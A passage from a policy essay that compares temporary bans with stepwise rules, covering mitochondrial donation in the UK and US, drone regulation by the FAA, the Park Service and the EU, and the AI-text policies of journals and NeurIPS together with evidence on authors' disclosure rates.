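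Sources differ on the number of patients. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* says that 19 women went through with the transfer, while the HFEA puts the number at 25. The paper's count of 22 includes women who had only started treatment, which may explain why the Trust's figure is lower but not why the HFEA's is higher.

The transfer always risks carrying some of the mother's mitochondria along with the nuclear DNA. EMJ's *Eight Babies Born After Mitochondrial Donation in Groundbreaking IVF Procedure* reports that faulty mitochondrial DNA was reduced by 95 to 100% in six of the children and by 77 to 88% in the other two. The treatment therefore greatly lowers the risk of disease but does not remove it in every case.

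Three of the eight children had some health problem in their first months or years. One developed high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat. The mother had high blood fats during the pregnancy, which could explain the child's. Eight children are too few to tell whether the procedure contributed to these problems.

Eight children are also too few to rule out fairly common harms. If a problem affected three in ten children, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the eight had it. The follow-up was short too. The clinic monitors the children closely for their first 18 months, but when the papers came out the youngest was five months old and the oldest a little over two years, according to Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*. The same article criticizes the long wait for any details, since a newspaper had already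 reported the first births in 2023. Researchers have good reasons to protect a handful of identifiable families, but a country that justifies a narrow tier by what it will learn ought to publish sooner.

### What Americans can learn without lifting the ban

American officials can learn from the British papers how much faulty DNA the transfer leaves behind, how many patients become pregnant and whether the children are healthy, without putting any American embryo at risk. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Britain's tier raises the chance that the United States will learn the truth during its own ban. This makes the American ban more attractive than it would be if no other country allowed the treatment, but it also makes the ban harder to justify year after year on the ground that nobody knows what will happen.

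Australia is already borrowing from the UK's work on mitochondrial donation. Monash University's *The UK report of the first babies born after mitochondrial donation* described the results as good news for Australian families, and Mary Herbert, who helped lead the Newcastle work, now heads a trial at Monash.

British data are not enough to answer every American question. They come from one expert clinic, and they concern women at high risk of passing on a serious disease, not women who want to improve their chances in ordinary IVF. They will also accumulate slowly, because the committee approved 35 patients in ten years, and at that rate there will not be hundreds of children to study soon.

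The larger problem is that no American institution has the job of using the evidence. The FDA's scientists normally weigh the data and ask for more when they receive an application, but the agency cannot accept one. Congress could order a review without changing the clause, and the review might well recommend waiting until the British children are older. It could also recommend treating mitochondrial donation separately from the editing of embryos' nuclear genes, which raises harder questions but falls under the same clause. The House bill for 2027 came nearly a year after the British results and kept the ban on both. FDA Law Blog counts another 143 provisions about the agency in the report that accompanies the bill, so a single clause will probably get little attention.

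### Patients who travel

The American ban binds the FDA and the clinics it regulates, but not patients. In 2016, a woman who had already lost two children to mitochondrial disease had the first child born after this kind of treatment for the disease. A New York doctor led the treatment, but the team transferred the embryo in Mexico.

Clinics abroad have since found a larger market for the technique among women without mitochondrial disease, selling it as a way to rejuvenate older eggs. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (2026), an August article on the Chinese science news site 科学网, summarises an investigation by the journal *Nature* that found such clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas. A clinic in Kyiv advertises packages from $7,400.

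The evidence for that use is thin. One study had 25 participants, six of whom gave birth, and another had 30, one of whom gave birth. Neither had a control group, so they cannot show that the transfer helped. Herbert told *Nature* that selling it on this basis was fundamentally wrong. In experiments, mice that carried two kinds of mitochondrial DNA developed heart and muscle problems only in adulthood, and many of the children born through these clinics may have no long-term monitoring.

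Some Americans openly travel abroad for fertility procedures that are not legal in the United States. WPLG's *South Florida couple's IVF journey leads to overseas fertility procedure* (2026) describes a couple who did so after years of failed IVF. They broke no law by going, and they appeared on local television.

Compliance with the letter of the US clause is probably close to complete, because no clinic can run an approved trial without the FDA. Nobody knows how many Americans get the blocked treatment abroad, since no authority counts the patients who leave. In Britain, a child born in the Newcastle programme adds to a medical record that other doctors can use, while a child born after private treatment abroad usually adds nothing. The US ban may still prevent many treatments because travel is expensive and takes effort, but mainly among people who cannot afford the trip.

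### What an expiry date does and does not secure

When a ban has an expiry date, lawmakers must publicly decide whether to renew it. The National Park Service never had to renew its drone ban, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, set no end date for its "temporary" ban on AI-written answers, so both bans could continue without further action. The Swiss parliament had to debate its moratorium five times and notify the WTO of its reasons, which gave opponents regular opportunities to object.

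Renewal also gives critics something to bargain with. As part of the 2022 extension, parliament ordered the drafting of a law on new breeding techniques, and it is hard to see when it would have done so if the ban had been permanent from the start.

A missed renewal would not have allowed unrestricted use in either country. Swiss law already has a three-stage approval process for GM plants, which the moratorium suspends for commercial growing. Without the budget clause, the FDA could receive applications for mitochondrial donation and still turn them down. Lawmakers were therefore choosing between a ban and an existing system of individual permits, which made the lack of a new law a weaker reason for renewal than it sounded. The Swiss had a better reason to renew, because they had not agreed on how to keep GM and non-GM crops apart.

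Neither expiry date led lawmakers to use the evidence. Swiss lawmakers had a research programme designed to inform their decision, but they renewed the ban for other reasons. By 2024 the science committee saw no point in consulting the public about another extension, because everyone's position was already known. Congress never commissioned research to go with its clause, and it votes on the clause with every budget, so there is seldom anything new to consider.

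A deadline that lawmakers can easily extend may slow the work it was meant to speed up, because officials who expect an extension have less reason to finish on time. The Swiss government missed its mid-2024 deadline and received a five-year extension of the moratorium, though the delay had legitimate causes, including a wish to avoid trade barriers with the EU.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got more from its 1976 moratorium on recombinant DNA research than Switzerland did from its ban on genetically modified crops. During the six-month moratorium, the council had its review board answer one question, and it acted on the answer. Swiss voters and lawmakers set an end date and paid for research, but did not say which findings would end the ban. A member of parliament who cared mostly about the reputation of Swiss cheese and vegetables could accept all the findings of NRP 59,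 the national research programme on these crops, and still vote to renew the ban.

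## How did drone bans compare with stepwise drone rules?

The two main US restrictions on drones had no expiry date. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, effectively banned commercial drone flights in 2007 and replaced the ban with general rules in 2016. The National Park Service closed its land to drones in 2014 and has kept it closed. The European Union instead sorted flights by risk.

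### The ban on paid flights

American hobbyists flew model aircraft under a 1981 FAA advisory notice, and some aerial photographers assumed that it covered them too. In February 2007 the FAA announced that it did not. Marshall (2016) explains in *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been* that this left two legal routes for everyone except hobbyists. Government bodies could apply for a certificate, and companies could apply for an experimental permit for research, training or marketing, but neither route allowed anyone to fly for payment.

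The rule therefore depended on a flight's purpose more than its danger. A hobbyist could photograph a farmhouse for fun, but an estate agent who took the same picture with the same drone was breaking the rules. In *Grounding Innovation*, Ravich (2018), a former general counsel of a drone company, calls the early restrictions "a de facto ban on all drone operations". That description is fair for businesses but goes too far overall, because hobbyists could still fly.

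The FAA set up a committee in 2008 to recommend drone rules. The committee reported in April 2009, but the agency did not publish a proposal until February 2015. Marshall attributes much of the delay to the number of reviews that a US regulation must pass, including comments from other agencies and approval by the White House budget office. Congress had ordered the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015, and the agency missed that deadline by almost a year.

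### What 5,541 exemptions taught the FAA

Congress had meanwhile provided a way around the ban in Section 333 of a 2012 aviation law, which let the FAA decide that particular drones could fly safely without the usual certificate of airworthiness. The agency first used this power for commercial operators in September 2014, when it exempted six film and production companies, according to AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight of Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016).

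The best account of the exemptions is *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. At first the FAA studied each application closely and took up to 215 days. In spring 2015 it began using contractors and a template to approve applications that closely resembled earlier ones. It granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 in all.

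The template made individual permits work almost like a general permit. The FAA did not check whether applicants had the pilot's licence their exemption required or understood its conditions. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although its exemption required five nautical miles, and admitted it had not read the exemption properly.

The FAA followed with general rules in June 2016, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), usually called Part 107. They took effect on 29 August and allowed anyone who passed an aviation knowledge test to fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) for payment. Pilots had to fly in daylight, keep the drone within sight, avoid flying over bystanders and, in most cases, stay at or below 400 feet. JD Supra (2016) reported that Part 107 "largely tracks" the conditions of the exemptions. The main relaxation was that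 pilots no longer needed a conventional licence.

The exemptions and Part 107 probably resemble each other because they came from the same earlier ideas. In February 2015, the FAA proposed limiting drones to daylight flights within sight and away from people. This was only five months after the first exemptions and before the agency issued most of the others. The proposal also drew on the committee's advice from 2009. It is therefore doubtful that the FAA learned from the exemptions which conditions worked.

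The exemptions could still have tested those ideas, since every holder had to report its flight locations, aircraft and any incidents each month. But the reports went to the FAA's air traffic staff, who did not routinely analyse them or pass them to the safety inspectors. One operator's reports showed illegal night flights for four months before a complaint led an inspector to ask for them. As Biber and Ruhl argue, individual permits can give a regulator information to pool across cases, but the regulator can use that information only if its staff read the reports.

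Section 333 contributed more to drone law than to knowledge of the risks. The FAA (2015) named it as the main legal authority for the proposal that became Part 107. It also let several thousand businesses fly legally for up to two years when they otherwise could not have.

### How many people flew illegally

Nobody knows how many businesses ignored the ban. Pilots and others reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 1,100 in 2015. The auditors analysed 1,411 reports and found that in 71% the drone's reported altitude was 400 feet or higher. The FAA authorised civil drones to fly no higher than 400 feet. In 4% of cases, a pilot took evasive action or declared a near miss.

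These figures are a poor measure of compliance. The FAA had not verified the reports, and it often could not identify the operator, so a sighting might have been of a hobbyist's drone, a company's drone or a bird. Sightings would also have risen with sales even if the share of people breaking the rules had stayed the same.

Penalties were rare. By April 2016 the agency had started 30 enforcement actions and collected $22,805. It had also sent at least 625 letters to educate people about the rules. However, it proposed a $1.9 million fine against one operator for 47 unauthorised flights over crowded areas.

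There was clearly a large unmet demand for legal permission. By 2 December 2016, three months after Part 107 took effect, the FAA had processed 22,048 applications for the new pilot certificate, about four times the number of exemptions it had ever granted. The two counts are not quite equivalent, because a company with one exemption could employ several pilots. Some applicants had presumably been flying illegally, but the FAA did not ask, so the count does not measure how many people the new rules moved from illegal to legal flying.

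### How Europe sorts drone flights

The European regulation of 2019 has applied since 31 December 2020. Each country had previously made its own rules for drones under 150 kg, so the regulation did not replace a European ban. France had allowed commercial flights since 2012, two years before the first American exemptions.

It makes no difference under the European rules whether anyone is paying for the flight. A flight can belong to the "open" category if the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within the pilot's sight and no more than 120 metres above the ground, keeps away from crowds, and neither carries dangerous goods nor drops anything. Weight and distance from people then place it in one of three subcategories:

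- **A1** is for the lightest drones. A drone under 250 g may pass over individual bystanders. One under 900 g that meets the relevant technical standard may not do so intentionally.
- **A2** is for drones under 4 kg that meet a further standard. They must stay 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode, and the pilot must pass an extra exam.
- **A3** is for heavier drones and for many that lack a class label. They must stay 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas, and fly where they will not endanger bystanders.

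A flight that breaks any of these limits moves up to the "specific" category. If it fits one of two standard scenarios, the operator can declare that it will meet the conditions. Otherwise the operator usually has to assess the risk and ask the national aviation authority for permission. Operators usually assess the danger to people on the ground first, based on the drone's size and speed and how many people are below, and then the chance of meeting another aircraft. Together these risks determine how much evidence the operator must provide on things like training, maintenance and emergency plans. An experienced company can also earn a certificate that lets it approve some of its own flights.

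The "certified" category covers drones carrying passengers, large drones flown over crowds, and drones carrying some dangerous cargo. Authorities can also put a flight in this category if they decide that only certifying the drone and its operator would control the risk. Countries can close particular areas to drones in any category, so the European system contains many local bans.

### One roof survey under both systems

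Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph a church roof in a town, using a 3 kg drone that meets the A2 standard. The drone will stay in sight at 40 metres, so the flight can be "open". The drone is too heavy for A1, and A3 flights are not allowed in towns. In A2, the surveyor needs no permission unless the town is in a restricted zone, but the drone must stay 30 metres from people in the street. If the street is too narrow for that, the surveyor can use low-speed mode, which reduces the distance to 5 metres. If the drone has to pass over pedestrians, the flight becomes "specific", and the surveyor must either assess the risk and apply for permission, or close off the street and try to meet a standard scenario.

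In the United States, the answer would have depended mostly on the year. In 2010, the surveyor could not legally do the job for payment. In 2015, the job required an exemption and a pilot's licence. From late August 2016, it required only the new certificate and a registered drone, provided the flight took place in daylight and did not pass over bystanders. If the church was near an airport, the surveyor also needed extra permission. Part 107 set no minimum horizontal distance from people, so it was more lenient than A2 in that respect.

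| Flight | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, by day, in sight and away from people | Exemption from 2014; no individual approval since August 2016 | No individual approval since the end of 2020; national rules before that |
| The same flight at night | Waiver from 2016; general permission since 2021 | Open category |
| Over a bystander, with a very light drone | Waiver from 2016; general permission since 2021, with conditions | Open category |
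| Beyond the pilot's sight | Waiver from 2016; general rule pending | Mostly the specific category |

By 2021 the two systems had become quite similar. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) divided drones into four categories, mostly by how badly they could injure someone, and allowed flights over people that had required a waiver under the 2016 rules.

The safety records do not show which approach worked better. Hobbyists and most open-category pilots do not report their flights, so nobody can calculate accidents per flight. The American sightings above date from 2014 to 2016, before the European rules existed, and depend on what pilots thought they saw from the cockpit. Europe could also draw on years of experience in its own countries and the United States when it wrote common rules.

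### Too strict before approval and too lax after it

Part 107 required waivers for riskier flights, and these became the next bottleneck. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (2018) reports that an inspector general's audit, which ended in September 2018, found that the FAA had trouble getting enough information from applicants, communicating with them and handling the number of requests. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *Key Takeaways from the Latest Major Study on Regulating Drones* (2018) that even a waiver to fly at night could take months, and that one to fly a drone out of sight was almost unobtainable.

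The National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2018), which the FAA commissioned, concluded that "fear of making a mistake" often made the agency too conservative about drones. Staff kept asking for more data to settle every uncertainty, but refused the flights that would have produced it. This is the problem of dependent learning, in which a regulator that waits for proof may never get it.

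The committee also found the FAA's method too subjective to produce consistent results. It wanted the agency to compare the risks of drones with risks that people already accept, and to count lives saved as well as lives endangered. For example, when a drone inspects a phone mast, a worker doesn't have to climb it. The committee said officials should begin by asking "How can we approve this?", and anyone who voted against a request should explain what would change their mind. For very low-risk flights, it suggested requiring insurance instead of a separate risk analysis.

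The FAA had good reason to be cautious. The committee itself credited the agency's near-zero tolerance for risk with much of the safety of American airspace. In 2016, the FAA did not know what would happen if an airliner's engine sucked in a small drone, and its radar could not detect small drones. Even with few drones flying, one collision could kill hundreds of people. These risks were a strong reason to keep drones away from airports and flight paths, but they did little to justify grounding a 2 kg drone over a wheat field.

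The inspector general had made almost the opposite complaint in 2016, that the FAA supervised drone operators too little. Both criticisms could be true because the agency spent its effort deciding who could fly and then paid little attention to what they did. It would have learned more by approving low-risk flights sooner and using the time saved to inspect operators and read their reports. The National Academies committee similarly recommended approving flights with restrictions, collecting data, and relaxing or tightening the restrictions as the data came in.

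### How many owners register their drones

Registration is the only American drone rule with an official estimate of compliance. Since December 2015, owners have had to register any drone weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 g). Congress later asked for an independent assessment by the National Academy of Public Administration. In its 2020 report, included in the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the academy estimated that owners had failed to register as many as 200,000 drones.

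The estimate started from 1.1 million recreational registrations. The FAA believed people owned 40% more recreational drones than that, a gap of 440,000. It attributed half the gap to hobbyists who legally used one registration for several drones, and between a quarter and a half to owners who had not registered. That gives 110,000 to 220,000 unregistered drones, or about 7 to 14% of recreational drones.

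Actual compliance was probably lower. The FAA assumed that every commercial drone was registered, but it had only about 400,000 commercial registrations in early 2020, even though it had estimated that more than 600,000 commercial drones were sold in 2016 alone. Some of the drones sold may never have flown, or the sales estimate may have been wrong. Estimates of recreational ownership were also uncertain because they relied on market reports and a survey of model-aircraft club members.

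In its reply to Congress, the FAA said that it tracked registrations every week and that each one was "an act of compliance". But the number of registrations does not show what share of drone owners registered. Registration also costs only $5 and takes a few minutes, so a high rate would be weak evidence that the same owners stay below 400 feet.

### Flying out of sight

Deliveries and long pipeline inspections require drones to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and the United States still has no general rule for such flights. The FAA has tested them in stages. Its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a first pilot programme from 2017 to 2020. In *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, Daleo (2026) reports that a second programme, BEYOND, ended in 2025 after identifying more problems to solve, and that a follow-on will examine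 flights at airports and across borders.

In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule, but the agency took until August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version, Part 108, was due on 7 December but had been under White House review since July.

The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones, except around airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would be a large change, because Part 107 drones must now give way to all other aircraft. The FAA reopened public comments on the point in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions. The delay is therefore partly due to unresolved safety questions. Pilots of small private planes would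 bear some of the burden of the new rule, and they have reason to ask for evidence that it is safe.

### The Park Service ban that outlived its memorandum

The National Park Service banned drones on its land before many people had flown them there. *Unmanned Aircraft* (2014), the memorandum behind the ban, described drone use as "relatively infrequent" and cited three incidents. A drone crashed into the Grand Canyon after its owner lost control near a crowd watching the sunset. Another scattered a herd of bighorn sheep in Zion National Park and separated lambs from adults. A third flew over more than 1,000 people at Mount Rushmore.

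The Park Service already had much of what it needed for graduated rules. An appendix to the memorandum listed permit conditions, such as designated flying areas, a safe distance from wildlife and spectators, limits on weight and wind speed, and an experienced companion for beginners. The agency could have tried these conditions with hobbyists at a few parks and recorded the results, but it instead applied them to the few people who obtained permits.

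No general regulation appears to have followed. In September 2024 the National Park Service's aviation manual stated that the agency had rescinded the memorandum and moved the policy into the manual. Each park must still issue its own drone ban, using the same general power to close areas that parks used in 2014. Parks would hardly need that power for drones if a national drone regulation existed. The National Park Service's *Drones*, a page for a park in San Antonio last updated in May 2025, still describes the policy as interim until the agency writes a regulation.

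The ban formally met its exit condition when the agency rescinded the memorandum, but visitors noticed no difference because the parks' own closure orders stayed in place. An exit condition that depends on rescinding one document does little if another document can keep the ban in force.

The Park Service did learn how to use drones itself. In 2014 it had not evaluated even its own flights, and headquarters had to approve each kind of use. A decade later, a park superintendent could approve a search-and-rescue flight orally after a documented risk assessment. The Park Service gained this experience from the uses it permitted, but it learned little about flights by ordinary visitors, which it continued to forbid.

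Rangers can enforce the ban with fines of up to $5,000 and up to six months in jail. A court ordered a Dutch tourist to pay about $3,200 after he crashed a drone into Yellowstone's Grand Prismatic Spring in August 2014. The memorandum did not call for parks to estimate how many visitors flew drones despite the ban, and the number of citations alone cannot show this because it also depends on how many rangers are watching.

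Oregon began writing rules for drone take-off and landing in early 2022, according to the Oregon Parks and Recreation Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operation Areas*. The state paused the drafting that April to consider public feedback, set up a working group and eventually adopted a rule.

### What the national forests could show

The US Forest Service, whose land often borders national parks, has taken nearly the opposite approach. It generally lets people fly drones from national forests if they follow FAA rules. It bans take-off and landing in designated wilderness, where the law restricts motorised equipment, and individual forests can close other places. Pilots must also stay away from wildfires, where a drone can force firefighting aircraft to land.

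The Park Service must put conservation first when it conflicts with recreation, while the Forest Service manages its land for several purposes, including timber and recreation. Famous viewpoints in the parks also draw denser crowds than most forest trails. So even if drones caused few problems in the forests, that would not prove they were safe at the Grand Canyon.

Bighorn sheep live both in national parks, where drones are banned, and on land where another agency allows drones. Researchers could compare how often drones disturb the sheep in places with similar terrain and numbers of visitors. Neither agency appears to have published such a comparison. Without allowing any extra flights in parks, the Park Service could have used one to decide whether to ban drones permanently or open some areas to them.

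## How did bans and disclosure rules on AI work at journals and conferences?

The National Park Service never estimated how many visitors flew drones despite its ban. Publishers can measure compliance better because every author and reviewer submits text that someone can later check for signs of AI.

### Ten months of prohibition at Science

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of January 2023, two leading scientific journals had set rules on AI-written text. Science banned it, while Nature allowed it if authors declared it.

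In a 2023 Science editorial, *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, announced a ban on authors using text, figures or images made by AI tools. The journals would treat a violation as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism. Thorp argued that authors already had to certify their work as original, and that text from ChatGPT was plagiarised from ChatGPT. He cited a study in which academic reviewers caught only 63% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written. The low detection rate was a reason for concern, but it also meant that the editors would have to rely mostly on authors' honesty to enforce the ban.

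The ban did not cover datasets that researchers deliberately generated with AI. The version that two of the journals' editors presented in slides also allowed AI text with "explicit permission from the editors" (Vinson and Kmec, in *AI in Publishing*).

Nature and its sister journals began with two principles, which the publishing standards organisation NISO (2023) reproduced. The first was that no language model could be an author, because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper. The second was that researchers who used one should say so in the methods section, the acknowledgements or another suitable place.

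Science replaced its ban with a disclosure rule on 16 November 2023. Authors could now use AI to help write a paper if they disclosed this in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and gave the full prompt and the tool's version in the methods section (Times Higher Education, *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, 2023). AI-made images still needed the editors' permission. Reviewers could not use AI, because this might breach the manuscript's confidentiality.

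Thorp and Valda Vinson, the executive editor, explained that they had started with a "very restrictive stance" because they thought it prudent to wait until it was clearer which uses scientists would accept. They also pointed to new policies from several organisations, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

By this account, the ban was interim, although the January editorial had not called it temporary and the ban, like Stack Overflow's on AI-written answers, had no end date. The editors learned what other editors and scientists thought acceptable, but they hardly needed a ban for that, since Nature was exposed to the same debate under a disclosure rule. Still, the ban probably did authors little harm, because it lasted under ten months and they could submit to other journals. The rule that replaced it also required more detail than the first version of Nature's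 rule.

### How much AI text authors use, and how little they declare

Most journals followed Nature's approach. In a study published in PNAS in early 2026, He and Bu tested whether such policies changed what authors did. They examined 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025 in 5,114 leading journals. About 70% of these journals required disclosure, and only 27 strictly banned authors' use of AI.

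He and Bu estimated the amount of AI text from the adjectives in abstracts. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts by people and 11 of every 1,000 by a language model. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 abstracts published one month, the best match is a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text. The method does this for all the adjectives at once and picks the mixture that makes the observed counts most likely. It estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers but can't identify which papers contain it.

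The estimates rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Two other methods based on word counts gave very similar trends. ZeroGPT, an online AI detector, agreed less closely, perhaps because it tends to miss lightly edited text.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, or 0.1%, in which the authors disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. He and Bu estimated that by then, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one with a disclosure.

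The true disclosure rate is probably higher than 0.1%. He and Bu looked in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect declarations through the submission system or the cover letter, which readers don't see. Some authors who disclosed nothing also broke no rule. Springer Nature, for example, does not require authors to disclose AI copy-editing, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*. But these exceptions are unlikely to explain most of the 40-to-1 gap.

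### Why the study cannot compare bans with disclosure

The parallel trends in He and Bu's study are evidence about disclosure rules but provide almost no evidence about bans. He and Bu grouped all journals with a policy together, and the 27 with bans made up less than 1% of that group. Even if those bans had eliminated AI text completely, the group's average would hardly have changed.

Because the study lacks adoption dates, it also counts a journal that wrote its first policy in December 2024 as having one throughout, even though the policy could not have affected a paper from 2023. The group without policies also changed, because nearly 800 more journals required disclosure by October 2025, and most of them had no policy in January. Both problems make the two groups look more alike than they would if the dates were known. Papers also take months to go from submission to publication, so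 the effects of recent policies would not yet show in the data.

A comparison with reliable dates might still find little difference, because many authors draft a paper before they know which journal will publish it. An author whose paper is rejected by one journal is unlikely to rewrite it to suit the next journal's AI policy.

Disclosure rules require people to declare their use of AI, not to reduce it, and about 97% of the journals that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing. The rules should therefore be judged by how many AI users declare it, whereas a ban fails if AI text grows. By that measure, the disclosure policies did badly. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one, so the policies seem to have made little difference.

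### What happens when journals ask

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, compared AI use disclosed in its submissions with use detected by Pangram, the software that ICML's organisers later used to study reviews. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports that Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. In the first half of 2025, it flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, but only 9% of submissions included a disclosure of AI use.

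If every author who disclosed using AI was also flagged, a quarter of the flagged authors disclosed it. The real share is probably lower, because some authors may have disclosed a use that left no trace in the abstract. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) also reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use, although AACR required it.

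Pangram could not tell whether a model had written an abstract, translated it or only edited it, and disclosure rules often treat those uses differently. For abstracts submitted to one of its meetings, AACR (2025) required authors to disclose AI that produced "new text or other material". If its journals apply the same rule, some of the flagged authors did not have to disclose anything.

JAMA and its sister medical journals have asked every author directly since 2023 whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report that authors declared using it in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, and 8% were for generating or drafting content.

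In early 2025, about 0.4% of the published papers in He and Bu's sample contained a disclosure, compared with about 4% of JAMA's submissions and 9% of AACR's. These figures cover different fields and compare published papers with submissions, but the size of the difference suggests that authors disclose more when a journal asks them at submission than when it only has a rule on its website. Even then, most AI use seems to go undeclared, and Perlis and colleagues thought underreporting was likely.

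### Why authors hide what they may do

He and Bu suggest that authors fear editors and reviewers might doubt the originality of their ideas or read the paper more harshly if they disclose using AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) put this explanation in its headline, but it is still a conjecture because the study did not survey authors. It is plausible because when almost nobody discloses, an author who does looks like a rare user of AI, when in fact only the disclosure is rare. No author gains by disclosing first, though the stigma should shrink as more people disclose.

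Authors may also not know what they have to disclose. A reader commenting on the Times Higher Education article had used Dragon, a voice recognition program, for years because of a disability. The reader wrote that Dragon is a form of AI, but that they would resent having to put it in the same category as ChatGPT. Publishers' rules also differ. Elsevier requires disclosure of most AI use, whereas Springer Nature exempts copy-editing, so an author who resubmits a rejected paper to another publisher may have to declare AI use that the first one exempted.

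Disclosure also takes work. In its 2023 rule, Science asked authors for the full prompt, which is easy to provide after a single request but tedious after a hundred messages with a chatbot. When He and Bu declared their own AI use, they took three paragraphs.

Disclosing AI use has drawbacks for an author, while saying nothing carries little risk because detectors can rarely prove how the author used AI. A journal can make authors more willing to disclose by asking for less detail, promising that reviewers will not see the answer, or making a false answer riskier than an honest one.

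### JAMA's rules for each use

In August 2026 the JAMA journals published stricter and more detailed rules on AI use. The rules are meant to tell authors when and how to disclose AI use and why some uses are prohibited, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The medical news site RheumNow summarised them in *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), whose author disclosed using AI to research and organise the article.

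| Use of AI | JAMA's rule |
|---|---|
| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed without disclosure |
| Preparing a manuscript, searching the literature, translating | Allowed with disclosure |
| Carrying out research, drawing graphs of results | Allowed with a full description |
| Generating or formatting references | Prohibited |
| Drafting opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments | Prohibited |
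| Creating or altering clinical images, video or audio | Prohibited, except as part of disclosed research methods |
| Writing replies to reviewers and editors | Prohibited |

These graduated rules sort uses of AI into several tiers by the harm that editors have seen. Editors had noticed more invented references, some of which credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. They had also received a surge of letters and opinion pieces, often by people with no expertise in the subject.

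Perlis and colleagues found a similar pattern in JAMA's own data. The odds of a declared AI use were 63% higher for letters than for reports of original research, and 44% higher for Viewpoints, a type of opinion article. Annette Flanagin, who co-wrote the study, is JAMA's executive managing editor, so the people responsible for the rules had this evidence. JAMA therefore learned something from its disclosure rule, even though compliance was low.

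JAMA may now find it harder to learn about AI use in letters. Disclosing that a letter was drafted with AI used to comply with the policy, but now it means admitting a violation, so fewer people will disclose it whether or not fewer people use AI.

### Freedom for most papers at NeurIPS, a near-ban for some

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, applied two different rules to authors in 2026. Its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) let authors write with any tool, as long as they took responsibility for the result. They had to describe AI that was an important part of their research method, but did not have to mention help with editing.

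The position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, required authors to write the paper substantially themselves. They could use AI in the research, but in the final text they could use it only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and they had to state how they had used it. The organisers reasoned that AI can produce slick text that departs from what its authors meant, which reviewers then have to check.

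*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that the organisers ran all 969 submissions through Pangram. The software divides a paper into short passages and scores it by the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. The organisers rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

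NeurIPS also published scores from 2025, before the new rule. The share of position papers scoring at least 50% rose from 28.5% that year to 70.5% in 2026. In the evaluations and datasets track, which the rule did not cover, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. The increases were 42 and 38 percentage points, so there is no sign that the rule slowed the growth of AI text. The comparison is rough, because the number of position papers nearly doubled and the new authors may have differed from the old ones. The rule may also have allowed some of the flagged text.

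Disclosure may have gone much better. The organisers later rescored the papers using shorter passages, which reduces the chance of exaggerating AI use, and about 600 still scored at least 50%. They took action against any paper scoring 80% or more. They also rejected papers scoring at least 50% if the authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it, which accounted for just 22 rejections. That leaves about 300 papers scoring between 50% and 80% that stayed in the competition. If the organisers applied their thresholds consistently, all 300 came with a declaration of some AI use.

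Those authors may have admitted only to copy-editing when they had used AI for more. Still, they were far more open than the authors in He and Bu's sample. NeurIPS made everyone answer a question and attest that they had followed the rule, and warned that it might reject the work of anyone who had not. It also treated authors who declared AI use more leniently, since a score of 60% led to rejection only if the author had declared none. The written policy did not mention this leniency, so the leniency cannot explain the answers in 2026, but it gives future authors a good reason to disclose.

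### A short-lived fall in AI-written reviews

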